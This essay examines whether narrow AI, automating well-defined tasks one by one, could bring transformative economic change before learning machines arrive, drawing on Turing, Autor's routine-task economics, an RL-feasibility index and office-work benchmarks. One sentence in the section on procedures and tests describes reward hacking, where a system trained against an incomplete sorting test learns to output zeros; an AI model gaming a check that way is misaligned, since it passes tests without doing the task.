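# How far narrow AI can automate well-defined tasks, and what it costs compared with machines that learn for themselves

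## Narrow AI, learning machines and the question between them

Narrow AI is artificial intelligence that owes its competence at each task to rules its developers wrote, examples they collected or practice they set up for that task. A learning machine would pick up new tasks while in use, from about as much instruction and experience as a person needs. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) made an early estimate of the labour needed to write, by the first approach, a program that could pass for a person in a typed conversation. In his test, which he called the imitation game, an interrogator exchanges messages with a machine and a human, both out of sight, and has to tell which is which.

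Turing doubted that satisfactory play would need more than about 10^9 binary digits of storage, half of what he gave as the content of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. He himself wrote about a thousand digits of program a day. If people have to write the whole store by hand at that speed, sixty workers in fifty years produce

60 × 50 × 365 × 1,000 ≈ 1.1 × 10^9 digits,

which just covers it. That is 3,000 person-years, on generous assumptions. Nobody takes a day off, for one thing: at 250 working days a year the same staff would need about 67 years. Nobody makes a mistake either, since Turing attached the condition that nothing went into the wastepaper basket. Muggleton, in *Alan Turing and the development of Artificial Intelligence*, remarks that Turing must have known from his work with an early computer how much programmers throw away in debugging. Turing's own comment on the sum was that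 "some more expeditious method seems desirable".

Turing proposed writing a program for a child's mind and then educating it. He reasoned that an adult mind is the product of an initial state, an education and other experience. He hoped that the initial state contained little mechanism and a great deal of blank paper, which would leave programmers little to do. He assumed that teaching the machine would take about as much effort as teaching a human child. He did not expect the first "child machine" to be any good. The experimenter would teach one, see how well it learned, and build another. This process would resemble evolution but be faster, because an experimenter who found a weakness could look for its cause.

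Turing also saw a limit to teaching by reward and punishment. If the teacher has no other way to communicate, the pupil can receive no more information than the number of rewards and punishments, so the teacher also needs a language for giving instructions. Muggleton finds three routes in Turing's paper (programming, learning from a blank start, and learning that draws on language and background knowledge) and thinks Turing favoured the last.

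Under the child-machine plan, a machine that has learned one subject needs only lessons to learn another, whereas a handwritten program for one competence is of little help with the next. *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment* (2024) reports Turing's 1951 warning that one could easily arrange a machine's experiences to force it into a form chosen in advance. He thought this "a gross form of cheating", nearly as bad as hiding a man inside. On this view, training can be just another way of programming. In the same passage, which *Passed the Turing Test* (2024) gives at greater length, he granted that a sufficiently elaborate machine could do well on any range of tests. But he said it would give itself away by repeating the same sort of mistake, because it could neither correct itself nor be argued out of the error.

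### Three uses of "narrow"

Writers on AI use "narrow" in at least three senses, and a system can be narrow in one sense but not another.

In its most familiar sense, narrow AI means one system for one task. Pennachin and Goertzel, in *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, describe it as programs that show intelligence in a specialised area, such as chess or medical diagnosis. AI100's *SQ5. What are the prospects for more general artificial intelligence?*, a chapter of a 2021 report by a Stanford University study panel, similarly describes systems that excel on specific tasks. This definition is hard to apply to systems that perform several tasks. AlphaZero, a program from the company DeepMind, plays chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) still classes it as narrow because it got its skill from playing more than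 five million games against itself, not from generalising. That classification depends on how AlphaZero acquired its skill, regardless of how many different games it can play. Language models are even harder to fit into the definition. Kriuk (2026), in *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, points out that a single model translates, summarises, answers questions and writes code, and that calling all of this one domain makes the word "domain" meaningless.

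In a second sense, a system is narrow if its skills are fixed before anyone uses it. This is close to what Goertzel (2023), in *Generative AI vs. AGI*, means by "closed-scope" AI. He argued that the language models of that year were narrow, even though their scope was wider than any single human mind's, because it was limited to tasks exemplified on the internet when developers trained them. People keep inventing tasks that the training data could not have included; much of what is on the internet now would have made no sense to people a century ago. Goertzel works for organisations that pursue other AI designs, and the models he examined are three years old, so his verdict on their abilities deserves some caution, but the distinction he draws does not depend on that verdict.

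The third sense concerns who adapts the system. Kriuk, in an independently published monograph, calls a system narrow in a given setting if a human has to change it from outside whenever the setting changes in a way that calls for different behaviour. Rewriting a prompt counts as such a change, just as retraining does. If no person makes a particular design decision, a default or an automated search makes it, and the remaining question is where to count the cost. Kriuk asserts that every AI system in production is narrow, including large language models, but he infers this from his definition, not from a survey of deployed systems. Goertzel similarly but more modestly observes that humans generally have to reprogram or reconfigure a narrow system after a small change to its context or specification.

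Three cases show how the senses come apart.

| Case | One system, one task | Skills fixed before use | Developers paid for each skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chess engine | narrow | narrow | narrow |
| A spam filter that adjusts to the messages its user marks as junk | narrow | not narrow | narrow |
| A language model with thousands of separately trained skills, which learns nothing lasting in use | not narrow | narrow | narrow |

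The chess engine is easy to classify. The spam filter keeps learning in use, but it learns only one thing, and only because engineers decided what it should look at and gave the user a button for correcting it. If the user also wants the remaining mail sorted into invoices and complaints, someone has to build that. Suppose the language model has thousands of skills, such as drafting contracts, reconciling accounts and booking flights, and that somebody made a data set or practice exercise for each one. It looks general to its users, but a user who needs a skill it lacks has to wait for a developer to add it.

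From here on, "narrow AI" has the third meaning, which is the useful one for a question about cost. Neither the number of skills a system has nor the date its training ended shows what the next skill will cost.

The choice has two consequences that may seem odd. First, narrowness comes in degrees and applies skill by skill. A model trained on general text may turn out to translate between two languages although nobody set out to teach it that pair. That skill has no separate cost, so the model is not narrow with respect to it. Second, narrowness depends on a system's history, so two programs could play identical chess and only one of them be narrow. This is uncomfortable but right for the purpose. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a discussion of the views of the AI researcher François Chollet, reports his point that training data and prior knowledge can inflate performance at a game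 like chess or Go. Chollet equates intelligence with how efficiently a system acquires new skills, which a score at one game does not measure.

A learning machine is defined by how it acquires its skills. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), the more common name for what lies beyond narrow AI, is less clearly defined. Some of the definitions Kriuk collects require a system to do any intellectual task that a competent human can. Others are based on what it can learn to do with a reasonable amount of experience. He notes that a very large collection of narrow skills could come close to meeting the first kind of definition without being what its proponents had in mind. The definition of a learning machine is of the second kind, and it states explicitly that the machine needs no more practice than a person would (high sample efficiency) and keeps what it has learned (continual learning).

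### How present systems acquire their skills

Language models acquire most of their general knowledge in pretraining, the first stage, when developers train them on very large amounts of general text and other data. The model usually learns by predicting missing words. In AI100's example, a model given the words "I really enjoyed reading your" should give "book" a higher probability than "coffee" as the next word. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the missing words.

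Fine-tuning means further training an existing model on data for a particular task or field. A hospital might fine-tune a pretrained model on several thousand radiology reports, each paired with a doctor's summary.

In reinforcement learning (RL), a system attempts a task and receives a score, called the reward, and training adjusts the system towards the attempts that scored well. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo learned partly this way, and its only score was whether it had won. Few jobs have such a clear result. AI100 notes that a human programmer usually defines the reward for a single domain.

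In-context learning uses instructions and examples in the model's current input without changing the model. For example, a clerk pastes in five invoices with the correct account codes, and the model codes a sixth. If the clerk starts with an empty input the next morning, someone has to supply the examples again. So in-context learning resembles what a learning machine would do, except that nothing accumulates unless a person or another program stores it.

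These methods distribute costs differently. One round of pretraining serves every task the model will ever do, while fine-tuning and RL are mostly expenses for particular tasks, and the work of writing good instructions tends to fall on the user. All four methods are general, in that developers can apply the same procedure to law or to logistics, but a general method doesn't necessarily produce a general system. AlphaGo's successors needed far fewer human games, less knowledge specific to Go, and eventually not even the rules in advance, but the strategies they learned were still for one game. AI100 notes that the methodology for producing the Go player was general, "but the Go player was not". A general method can make the next task much cheaper to automate, but automating it still costs something.

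### Transformative change and the argument

The grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy did much to popularize the term "transformative AI". In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) set out the foundation's definition, which is AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or larger than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. Readers tend to imagine something smaller. *Defining Unpacking Transformative AI* finds that the term is used for change on two quite different scales, that of electricity or the internal combustion engine and that of the industrial revolution itself. Open Philanthropy later published a clarification because people kept associating the term with the "fourth industrial revolution" of business literature. The clarification charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being through recorded history, and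 these changed much more after the first industrial revolution than around the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars. In what follows, transformative change means economic and social change on the scale of the industrial revolution. AI that changed office work as much as the spreadsheet changed bookkeeping would fall well short of that.

Karnofsky also gave a more detailed definition, which an AI system can meet in any of three ways. It could do the tasks that in 2016 accounted for most full-time jobs or more than half of the world's wages, unaided and at roughly the cost of human labour. It could perform all the functions of human scientists in developing a technology that drives the transition. Or it could drive the transition itself, for example through surveillance or autonomous weapons. He noted that a system might qualify while lacking many human abilities, because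 its effects could come from a fairly small number of domains.

Karnofsky's definition permits, but does not establish, the conclusion that transformative change could come before a learning machine. The argument for this conclusion has four premises.

1. Present techniques can automate well-defined tasks, given enough effort.
2. Enough valuable work consists of such tasks, or people can turn it into such tasks.
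3. The effort is affordable.
4. Developers can make the effort quickly.

The first premise is about what is possible, whatever the cost. A task is well defined, roughly, if its inputs and actions are bounded, someone can check the result, and the cases that arise in use resemble those the developers worked with. Turing's sixty programmers are an extreme example of the same idea, that enough labour can replace a machine that learns.

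How much work is "enough" in the second premise depends on which of Karnofsky's routes one has in mind. If the change comes from replacing labour across the economy, the measure is something like a share of total wages. If it comes from faster science, a much smaller set of tasks might be enough, provided those tasks are the ones holding research up. The clause about turning work into well-defined tasks is there because employers can rearrange a job to suit a machine, as an insurer does when it replaces customers' letters with a form of twenty fixed fields.

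The third premise compares the cost of building and maintaining the automation with the cost of paying people. Kriuk observes that the one-off expense of tuning a system is tolerable when tasks are few, stable and long-lived, because it is spread over years of use. He thinks deployment increasingly involves many changeable, short-lived tasks, for which the expense becomes intolerable. The comparison also depends heavily on how far one task's solution carries over to the next. Karnofsky described this in 2016 as an open question. AI might advance through a very large number of specialised insights, or a few broadly applicable approaches might bring rapid progress on a wide variety of tasks at once. He saw suggestive evidence for the second possibility in the preceding years' progress.

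Any claim about speed needs a separate assumption about how far the work can be divided. Turing estimated that sixty programmers would need fifty years. Their salaries would be a small item in any government's budget, but fifty years is a long time to wait. In theory, 3,000 programmers could finish in one year, but only if the work divides into 3,000 parts that people can write at the same time and then fit together.

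The conclusion is weaker than it may sound. It could hold even if a learning machine arrived next year and was far cheaper than anything developers can build task by task. It also does not require narrow AI to grow into general intelligence, so someone could accept all four premises and still agree with Goertzel that incremental improvement of language models is not a viable way to reach human-level AGI. Rejecting one of the premises removes this argument for the conclusion but does not show that the conclusion is false.

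## What makes a task well defined

Premises 1 and 2 depend on which tasks count as well defined. A task is well defined if its inputs and actions are bounded, a person or program can check the result, and the cases that come up in use resemble those the developers used to build the system.

A task can meet each of the three conditions to a greater or lesser degree. Inputs and actions are bounded if someone can say in advance what kinds of input will arrive and what the worker or machine may do in response. There can still be many of them. A clerk who copies the date, supplier, tax and total from invoices sees thousands of layouts but always fills in the same four fields. Checking has to be affordable as well as possible, because developers usually need to check a great many attempts. If the only judges are three senior surgeons who meet a year after the operation and often disagree, a system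 will get little feedback to learn from. Whether new cases resemble earlier ones depends on the system and its surroundings as much as on the task. A program built on British invoices may start failing when its owner buys a Japanese subsidiary, although the task is still called reading invoices.

A well-defined task can be very hard. Finding a proof of a stated theorem, in a formal language that a computer can check, may be beyond every living mathematician. Most adults can organise a closet, but they would struggle to say exactly what makes a closet organised. *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* (Autor, 2014) gives organising a closet as an example of a job that resists automation. Repeating a task often doesn't make it well defined either. A nursery teacher comforts crying children every day, but what works for one child fails with the next. A company moves its customer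 records from an old database to a new one only once, and that job can meet all three conditions. Repetition does affect whether automation pays, because it spreads the fixed cost over more work.

"Routine" is the term most likely to cause confusion, because economists use it in a technical sense that depends on how people specify a task.

### Procedures, tests and examples

One way to specify a task is to write down the procedure. A payroll program, for example, multiplies hours by the hourly rate, looks up the tax and subtracts it. The other way is to describe a correct result, by a test or by examples, and leave the procedure open. For sorting a list of numbers, the test is that the output contains the same numbers as the input and that none is smaller than the one before it. If the programmer leaves out the first condition, a program that returns only zeros passes, and a system trained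 against that test may well learn to do this, which is called reward hacking.

For most of the history of computing, as Autor describes it, automating a task required a programmer to understand the full sequence of steps and then write a program that made the machine carry them out. Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003), in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, built an influential account of the labour market on this fact. They call a task routine if machines can accomplish it by following explicit programmed rules. Their earliest example is the Jacquard loom of 1801, which wove patterns according to instructions on punched cards. Monitoring the temperature of a steel finishing line and moving a windshield into place on an assembly line are also routine in this sense. Autor later stressed that such tasks are routine because people can codify them, not because they are mundane.

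Many tasks that people find trivial are not routine in this sense, because nobody can state the rules. The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". He observed that a thorough schooling in the theory of the motorcar cannot replace a driver's skill. Autor named this Polanyi's paradox. In 2003 he and his co-authors classed driving through city traffic and reading scrawled handwriting on a personal cheque as nonroutine, since both need visual or motor processing that no one at the time could express as programmable rules.

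Their model of production is short enough to give whole:

Q = (L_R + C)^(1−β) × L_N^β, with β between 0 and 1.

Q is output, L_R and L_N are the amounts of routine and nonroutine labour, and C is computer capital. Because the formula adds C to L_R, computers can replace routine workers one for one, and employers will pay no more for routine work than the equivalent computing costs. Nonroutine labour is outside the bracket, so cheaper computers make those workers more productive without replacing them. The paper tested the model on the task requirements of American jobs from 1960 to 1998. From the 1970s on, routine work declined and nonroutine analytic and interactive work grew, mostly in the industries that were computerising fastest. By the paper's estimate, the model could explain 60% of the shift in demand towards college-educated workers between 1970 and 1998. So in those decades, whether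 someone could write down the rules for a task was a good guide to whether firms would automate it.

Whether people can write down the rules for a task is now a worse guide to whether a machine can do it. Autor and colleagues noted in 2003 that pattern-recognising software such as neural networks was under development but had played little part in the computer revolution so far. By 2014 Autor was describing machines that learn from human examples as computer science's way round Polanyi's paradox, because they infer rules that people apply but cannot state. A bank, for example, can collect a hundred thousand images of cheques, each with the amount a clerk typed in, and train a system to produce the same amounts. Nobody has to explain what makes a seven look like a seven. People only need to recognise a right answer, which they can do for far more tasks than they can write rules for. Reading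 cheques is therefore well defined, though it was never routine in the sense Autor and colleagues used in 2003.

Tacit knowledge still causes problems when a system learns from examples, but the problems are different. People sometimes disagree about what a good result is, so their examples contradict each other. Sometimes the examples leave out the information a person used to decide. A loan officer may turn an applicant down because of a hesitation on the telephone, but the file will contain only the income, the debts and the refusal. Examples also cover less than rules. A rule for calculating tax applies to any salary, including one the programmer never thought of, but a system that learns from examples has to generalise to cases they don't contain. This is the main reason a definition of "well defined" that includes learning systems must require new cases to resemble the examples, a condition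 that matters much less for a payroll program.

### Whether a precise description is enough

A remark by the mathematician John von Neumann is the best-known support for premise 1, the claim that present techniques can automate well-defined tasks. The physicist E. T. Jaynes, who heard von Neumann speak on computers in Princeton in 1948, recounts the remark in *Probability Theory* (2003). When an audience member objected that a mere machine could not really think, von Neumann replied that if the questioner would say precisely what a machine could not do, "I can always make a machine which will do just that".

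This claim is true but nearly trivial if the questioner has to describe a procedure step by step, because a complete enough description of the steps is already a program. If he only has to describe the result, the claim is much stronger, but it does not hold in general.

The halting problem is the standard example of a well-defined task that cannot be fully automated. The task is to take any computer program and its input, and report whether the program will eventually stop or run for ever. No program can do this correctly in every case, a result that goes back to a proof Turing published in 1936. If somebody had written such a program, H, a programmer could use it to write another program, D. D would take the text of any program and use H to find out whether that program stops when given its own text as input. D would then run for ever if H answered "stops", and stop if H answered "runs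 for ever". Given its own text, D would do the opposite of what H reported about it, so H would be wrong in at least that case, and a program that is always right cannot exist.

The halting problem is exactly stated, but it isn't well defined by the three conditions. The input can be any program, and although waiting long enough will confirm that a program stops, no general method can confirm that one runs for ever. If the inputs are bounded, the problem becomes solvable in principle. A program whose entire changeable state fits into 1,000 bits has only 2^1000 possible states, so if it hasn't stopped after that many steps, it has returned to an earlier state and will repeat for ever. A machine could settle the question by counting steps, but 2^1000 is about 10^301, which is far too many for any machine to count in practice.

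Von Neumann's remark conflates the claim that a program for the task exists with the claim that people can find and run one with the resources they have. A program exists for any task with a finite number of possible inputs, because a table can list the right output for each. A black-and-white scan of an invoice with a million dots can take 2^1,000,000 forms. A table with a row for each form would give the correct reading of every such scan, but it would be far too long for anyone to write.

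Scheduling shows the same gap in a task that businesses have. A print shop has 25 jobs for one press, and the time needed to clean the press between jobs depends on which colour follows which. The owner wants the order with the least cleaning time. There are 25! ≈ 1.6 × 10^25 possible orders, and a computer that tried a billion a second would need about 490 million years. A well-known shortcut finds the best way of completing each subset of the jobs and uses those results to solve larger subsets, which takes roughly n² × 2^n steps for n jobs. At the same speed, 25 jobs take about 2 × 10^10 steps, or 20 seconds, and 60 jobs take about 4 × 10^21 steps, or 130,000 years. Commercial software often finds the best order for real shops much sooner, but nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. The owner can also change the test. If she only needs to finish by six o'clock, many orders may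 do, and checking any one of them takes a moment.

Jaynes anticipated objections from undecidability and answered that the human brain already thinks. This doesn't resolve the halting problem, which people can't solve in general either. It does support premise 1, which concerns work that employers now pay people to do. The brain is a physical system that already does such work on a modest supply of energy, so the work doesn't inherently require the astronomical resources described above. But the brain's example doesn't show that developers know how to build a machine that does the same. Jaynes said the real limitation was "not knowing exactly what 'thinking' consists of", which is close to Polanyi's point.

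Premise 1 can't be proved from the nature of computers. Breaking a good cipher meets all three conditions, since its inputs are bounded, anyone can check the answer at once and the cases never change in kind, yet the cipher was designed so that no practical amount of effort would break it. For tasks that people already do, premise 1 is a generalisation from experience. When such tasks have met the three conditions, developers who put in enough work have tended to succeed. This is decent evidence, but it doesn't show how much work is enough, which is all that matters for premise 3.

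### Chess, invoices, driving and projects

Chess meets the conditions about as well as any task can. A position has a few dozen legal moves, and the rules settle who has won and stay the same from year to year. Chess also shows that Polanyi's paradox is less of an obstacle than it seems. Grandmasters cannot state how they judge a position, but programmers did not need that explanation, because a machine can win by searching far more moves than a person could. Autor and colleagues make the same point with cash machines, which took over much of a bank teller's work although they cannot verify a signature or make polite conversation.

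Invoice reading is nearly as well defined, but it has two weaknesses. New suppliers use new layouts, so the invoices change over time. The check is also only as accurate as the records it relies on. If the clerks who entered the original data put the delivery charge under tax half the time, the system will learn to do the same.

Driving is harder to classify. A driver can only steer, brake, accelerate and signal. A crash is easy to recognise, but whether a driver cut in too sharply is a matter of opinion. Most of the difficulty comes from the variety of inputs. A mattress may lie in the road, or a policeman may wave traffic through a red light, and developers can prepare for a thousand such events and still miss the next one. City driving could not be automated in 2003, but after very expensive development, driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several cities. Their operators achieved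 this partly by training the systems on enormous numbers of examples and partly by confining the cars to districts they had mapped and tested, which keeps the situations the cars meet close to those already covered.

Running a project is the most difficult of the four. The software entrepreneur Steve Newman has argued that a project is not a bundle of tasks. If he is right, a machine that could do every task in a project might still be unable to run it. A hospital that replaces its patient records system might afterwards list the 200 tasks this took, and perhaps each of them, given the right inputs, was well defined. But nobody had the list at the start. Somebody had to notice in the third month that the pharmacy kept its own records, decide that this mattered more than the training schedule, and drop six planned tasks to make room for nine others. The hospital found out a year later whether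 those decisions were good, and could only judge them together.

Errors also add up. Suppose a project has 200 tasks, a machine gets each one right 99% of the time, mistakes are independent, and any mistake makes the project fail. The project then succeeds with probability 0.99^200, or about 13%. That is too pessimistic, because people catch and fix mistakes. If they fix nine in ten, the probability rises to 0.999^200, or about 82%. But success then depends largely on noticing mistakes, a skill that may not be on anyone's list of tasks.

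But employers can change a project to make more of it well defined. Autor and colleagues cite a 1960 remark by the economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon that control of the environment is a substitute for flexibility. In a blog post on Autor's work, Wladawsky-Berger (2014) describes this as one of two ways to computerise tasks that seem to need judgement. One is to engineer the machine's surroundings so that it has less to adapt to, and the other is to use machine learning to make the machine more adaptable. A software company that sold the same records system to 300 hospitals could insist on one format for pharmacy data, a fixed order of work and an automatic test at each step. By the 300th installation, little of the original project would remain, and most of that would be well defined.

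Autor himself was wary of this reply. An article published by IEET, a technology think tank, reports his view that neither route is as impressive as it looks, and discusses the warehouse robots that Amazon acquired with the company Kiva. Amazon arranged whole warehouses around these robots, which carried shelves to people who still picked out the goods. Reorganising work often reduces the part that needs flexibility without removing it. Designing the new arrangement also takes labour, which is worthwhile only if many projects are alike. Newman's objection therefore seems right about one-off projects, but for projects that many organisations repeat, the difficulty becomes one of cost.

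### Scoring American jobs

Premise 2 is that enough valuable work consists of well-defined tasks, or could be made to. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink, 2026) is the most direct attempt to measure something close to this across a whole economy. It covers almost every task in O*NET, a US database that breaks 894 occupations into 17,951 task statements, and estimates how feasible it would be to build an RL environment in which a pretrained model could learn each task.

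A language model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, did the scoring. It first decided whether the task needs a body. Tasks that do, such as laying floors, score zero. The rest received marks from 1 to 10 on eight features: how objectively someone can verify the result, how cheaply developers can simulate the setting, how much of the relevant information is available in digital form, how uniform the cases are, how few decisions depend on earlier ones, how quick and specific the feedback is, whether software can reach the necessary tools directly, and whether the work leaves a product that others can inspect. The occupation matters as well as the wording. "Prepare reports" gets a high score for a statistical assistant, who formats tables, and a low one for a chief sustainability officer. The index for a task is

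(average mark − 1) / 9 × 100,

and an occupation's score is the average over its tasks, weighted by their importance.

About 44% of the tasks failed the physical test, and the others averaged 52. In an earlier version, scored by an older model, data entry keyers, correspondence clerks and proofreaders ranked highest, while dishwashers and stonemasons scored zero. Scores peak in fairly well-paid occupations (the eighth of ten wage groups) and at middle seniority, and executives score lowest of any seniority level. If the scores are roughly right, RL could reach well-paid work as well as cheap labour, which supports premise 2. Digital tasks did best on access to tools and on having an inspectable product, both averaging 6.6. The difficulty lies in uniformity of cases (4.4) and verification (5.2), where they scored lowest and which correspond to the conditions about resemblance and checking.

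Earlier measures used different criteria. For the best known, which Tyna Eloundou and colleagues published in 2024, raters judged whether a language model could at least halve the time a task takes without loss of quality. The table shows how strongly four variants of that measure correlate with the RL index across occupations, first for all tasks and then for only those that passed the physical test.

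| Variant of the earlier measure | All tasks | Digital tasks only |
|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 0.576 | 0.549 |
| Tasks that need extra software count half | 0.912 | 0.379 |
| Tasks that need extra software count fully | 0.888 | 0.005 |
| Count half, with human raters | 0.854 | −0.102 |

The numbers in the middle column are high largely because the measures agree that language models cannot do physical work. The measures agree much less on digital work, and the correlation with the human raters' scores is slightly negative there. Air traffic controllers, power plant operators and railroad conductors score low on the earlier measure because they handle little text, but high on the RL index because instruments quickly show whether an action worked. On digital tasks, physicists, editors and writers score high on the earlier measure but low on the RL index. A language model can save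 a writer hours, but developers cannot easily build a grader for good writing. A high score on the older measures is therefore poor evidence that a task is well defined.

The RL index is better evidence, but it has some large limitations. A score of 52 does not mean that a machine could do 52% of the work, and Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink set no threshold above which a task counts as learnable. The features are weighted equally, so a high mark on one can make up for a low mark on another, which the three conditions do not allow. A task with marks of 9 on seven features and 1 on verification would score 78, although nobody could tell whether the machine had done it properly. Such cases are probably rare, because the marks mostly rise and fall together. The scoring instructions also allow methods that are plausible within five years, whereas premise 1 is about techniques that already exist.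 Two other language models ranked the occupations almost identically, but they may share the same errors, and Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink leave testing the index against actual automation to later work. They say that costs, wages and legal constraints will decide what firms automate.

O*NET describes a job as a list of tasks, and averaging scores over that list assumes that the job is nothing more. Newman denies that a project is only a list of tasks. A hospital administrator's tasks could all score high even if she spends most of her day deciding which one to do next. The index can also understate automation, because it scores each task as people do it now and leaves out robots, older kinds of software and any rearrangement of the work. Human dishwashers score zero, although machines have long done most of the washing in many restaurants.

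## How much specified work current AI systems do

Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink's index estimates which tasks a model could learn but does not measure what models do now. To measure that, researchers give models realistic work and have people or a program judge the results.

AI models score highest on the most tightly specified tasks. Kryukov and Petrov (2026) tested models three times on each of 21 coding tasks in Ruby on Rails, a toolkit for building web applications. Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.1 solved 58 of its 63 runs, or 92%, for about $1.20 a run. Operating ordinary software through the screen is harder. OpenAI reported that its model GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests this skill. On AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, the best score in November 2026 was 53.9%, by Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude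 Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*.

These percentages can't be compared directly, because each test's writers choose how hard it is. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index are easier to interpret because both compare a model's work with a paid professional's work on the same request.

### GDPval

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's test of ordinary office work. The researchers took the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP and picked 44 mostly digital occupations within them that pay the most in total wages. They hired people from those occupations, with 14 years' experience on average, to write 30 tasks per occupation, or 1,320 in all. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and the expert's own finished work. In one, an account manager at a medical equipment maker has to send a prospective client a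 quote, using a price list in a spreadsheet and certain World Health Organization standards. The average task takes a professional about seven hours.

OpenAI uses 220 of the tasks for grading, five per occupation. Another expert in the same occupation looks at the request, the files and two or more unlabelled results, and ranks the results. Each comparison takes over an hour. The model wins if the expert prefers its work to the human's, and ties if the expert rates them equally. Patwardhan and colleagues admit that the blinding is imperfect, because models have recognisable habits and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. Experts who judged the same comparison agreed 71% of the time, so a single verdict partly reflects the grader's taste.

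A win or a tie means only that an expert liked the model's work at least as much as a human professional's. The work may still contain errors or need checking before a client could use it. The usual score adds wins and ties together, so equal quality gives a score above 50% when some comparisons are ties. If two equally good professionals tie in a fraction t of comparisons, each wins or ties in (1 + t)/2 of them.

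The best model at launch, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of the time. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), a review by the research institute Epoch AI, reports that by February 2026 the top score was 74% (60% wins and 14% ties), for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro. With the same share of ties, work exactly as good as the professionals' would score 57%, so by then experts preferred the model's work to a colleague's more often than not.

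OpenAI has since built GDPval v2, an internal follow-up with longer assignments from consulting, finance and design. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that, by OpenAI's own figures, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 points higher on GDPval v2 than the previous model. This gain shows continued progress, but not how close the model comes to matching a professional.

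### The Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) covers whole freelance projects. The researchers bought samples of past work from freelancers on Upwork, for $41 on average, added some projects from elsewhere, and kept 240 in total. Each includes the brief, the input files and the finished work that the professional delivered. One client wanted a 3D model of a pair of earbuds and five animations of their features. Another wanted to see their emerald-cut engagement ring with a marquise-cut stone instead, in rose gold and in yellow gold. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. The averages are higher, at 28.9 hours and $633, because of a few large projects.

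Evaluators compare the model's output with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the model's as the commissioned work. The automation rate is the share of projects where the model's output satisfies the brief at least as well as the professional's. At launch in October 2025, the best agent (a model equipped to carry out many steps by itself) scored 2.5%, or 6 projects out of 240. In July 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8%, or 38 projects. Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026), a Dutch news article, gives the leaderboard of 10 November. Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 41.3%, or 99 projects, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 21.3% and GPT-6 Astra with 20.8%.

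The Center for AI Safety, which created the index with the data company Scale AI, says the score doubles every three months. That is consistent with the rise from 2.5% to 41.3%, which is about four doublings in a little over a year. Two more doublings would bring the score to 165%, so this pace has to end soon. The pace also depends heavily on a single model, since the record would be about half as high without Fable 5.2.

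Part of the rise comes from changes in the test, but most of it seems to come from better models. At launch each agent had an hour and at most $30 for a project, with little of the relevant software installed. By July it had 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications, a budget of $50 or $150, and a second agent that criticised drafts as a demanding client would. Models from 2025 could presumably have scored above 2.5% under those conditions, though it is hard to say by how much. Brand and Burnham report that Claude Opus 4.5 scored only about 4% even with the longer time limit and the extra software. In July, Fable 5 scored nearly twice as much as Claude Opus 4.8 in the same setup except for the larger budget, which it needed because it costs more per word.

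### Why the two tests disagreed

In February 2026 the best model matched or beat professionals in 74% of comparisons on GDPval but in 4% of projects on the Remote Labor Index. Both tests cover paid computer work and use human judges. A third test, APEX-Agents from the company Mercor, uses tasks from investment banking, management consulting and corporate law, and helps distinguish between the possible explanations for the gap.

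| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index | APEX-Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time for a person | 7 hours | 29 hours | 2 hours |
| Material given to the model | what the task needs | what the task needs | much more than it needs |
| Usual output | documents, spreadsheets, slides | 3D models, design, video, audio | short written answers |
| Judge | human experts | trained human evaluators | a language model with a checklist |
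| Top score, February 2026 | 74% | 4% | 30% |
| Newest top score given here | 74% (February) | 41.3% (November) | 49.6% (June) |

The June figure comes from Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026).

Task length explains the differences in scores poorly. The tests with tasks of 2, 7 and 29 hours had top scores of 30%, 74% and 4%, so the shortest tasks did not get the best results. The Remote Labor Index provides better evidence. The Center for AI Safety grouped its projects by how long they took a person and found that the models' success rate stayed flat or rose slightly with length. Current models cannot transcribe music, which a skilled person can do quickly, but they may take minutes to make digital art that takes a person hours. When it released Fable 5.2, Anthropic described an experiment in which the model coordinated over 1,000 subagents for eight days and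 produced a working operating system from an empty folder. One success that a company picked for its own announcement proves little about average performance, but it suggests that length itself is not the obstacle.

Missing context can't explain the gap either, because both tests supply everything the task requires in the request and the files. Context does matter when comparing these tests with a job. Models did worse on GDPval tasks when Patwardhan and colleagues removed some of the context, and the researchers note that working out what a task involves often takes effort in real life. APEX-Agents imitates this by mixing the relevant documents with duplicates and material from unrelated projects. Its lower scores are consistent with this clutter causing problems, but its developers also revised the tasks to make them harder for models, so the scores don't isolate the effect of the clutter.

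File formats are a better explanation. Over half of GDPval is research, and the results are mostly Office files, whereas the Remote Labor Index favours work that an evaluator can judge by looking or listening. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* reports why the agents tested at launch failed. Of the failures, 45.6% involved poor quality, such as childlike drawings, 35.7% incomplete work, 17.6% corrupt, empty or wrongly formatted files, and 14.8% inconsistencies, such as a house that changed shape between views. The few successes were in sound effects, logos, report writing and data retrieval, the last two of which are close to what GDPval contains.

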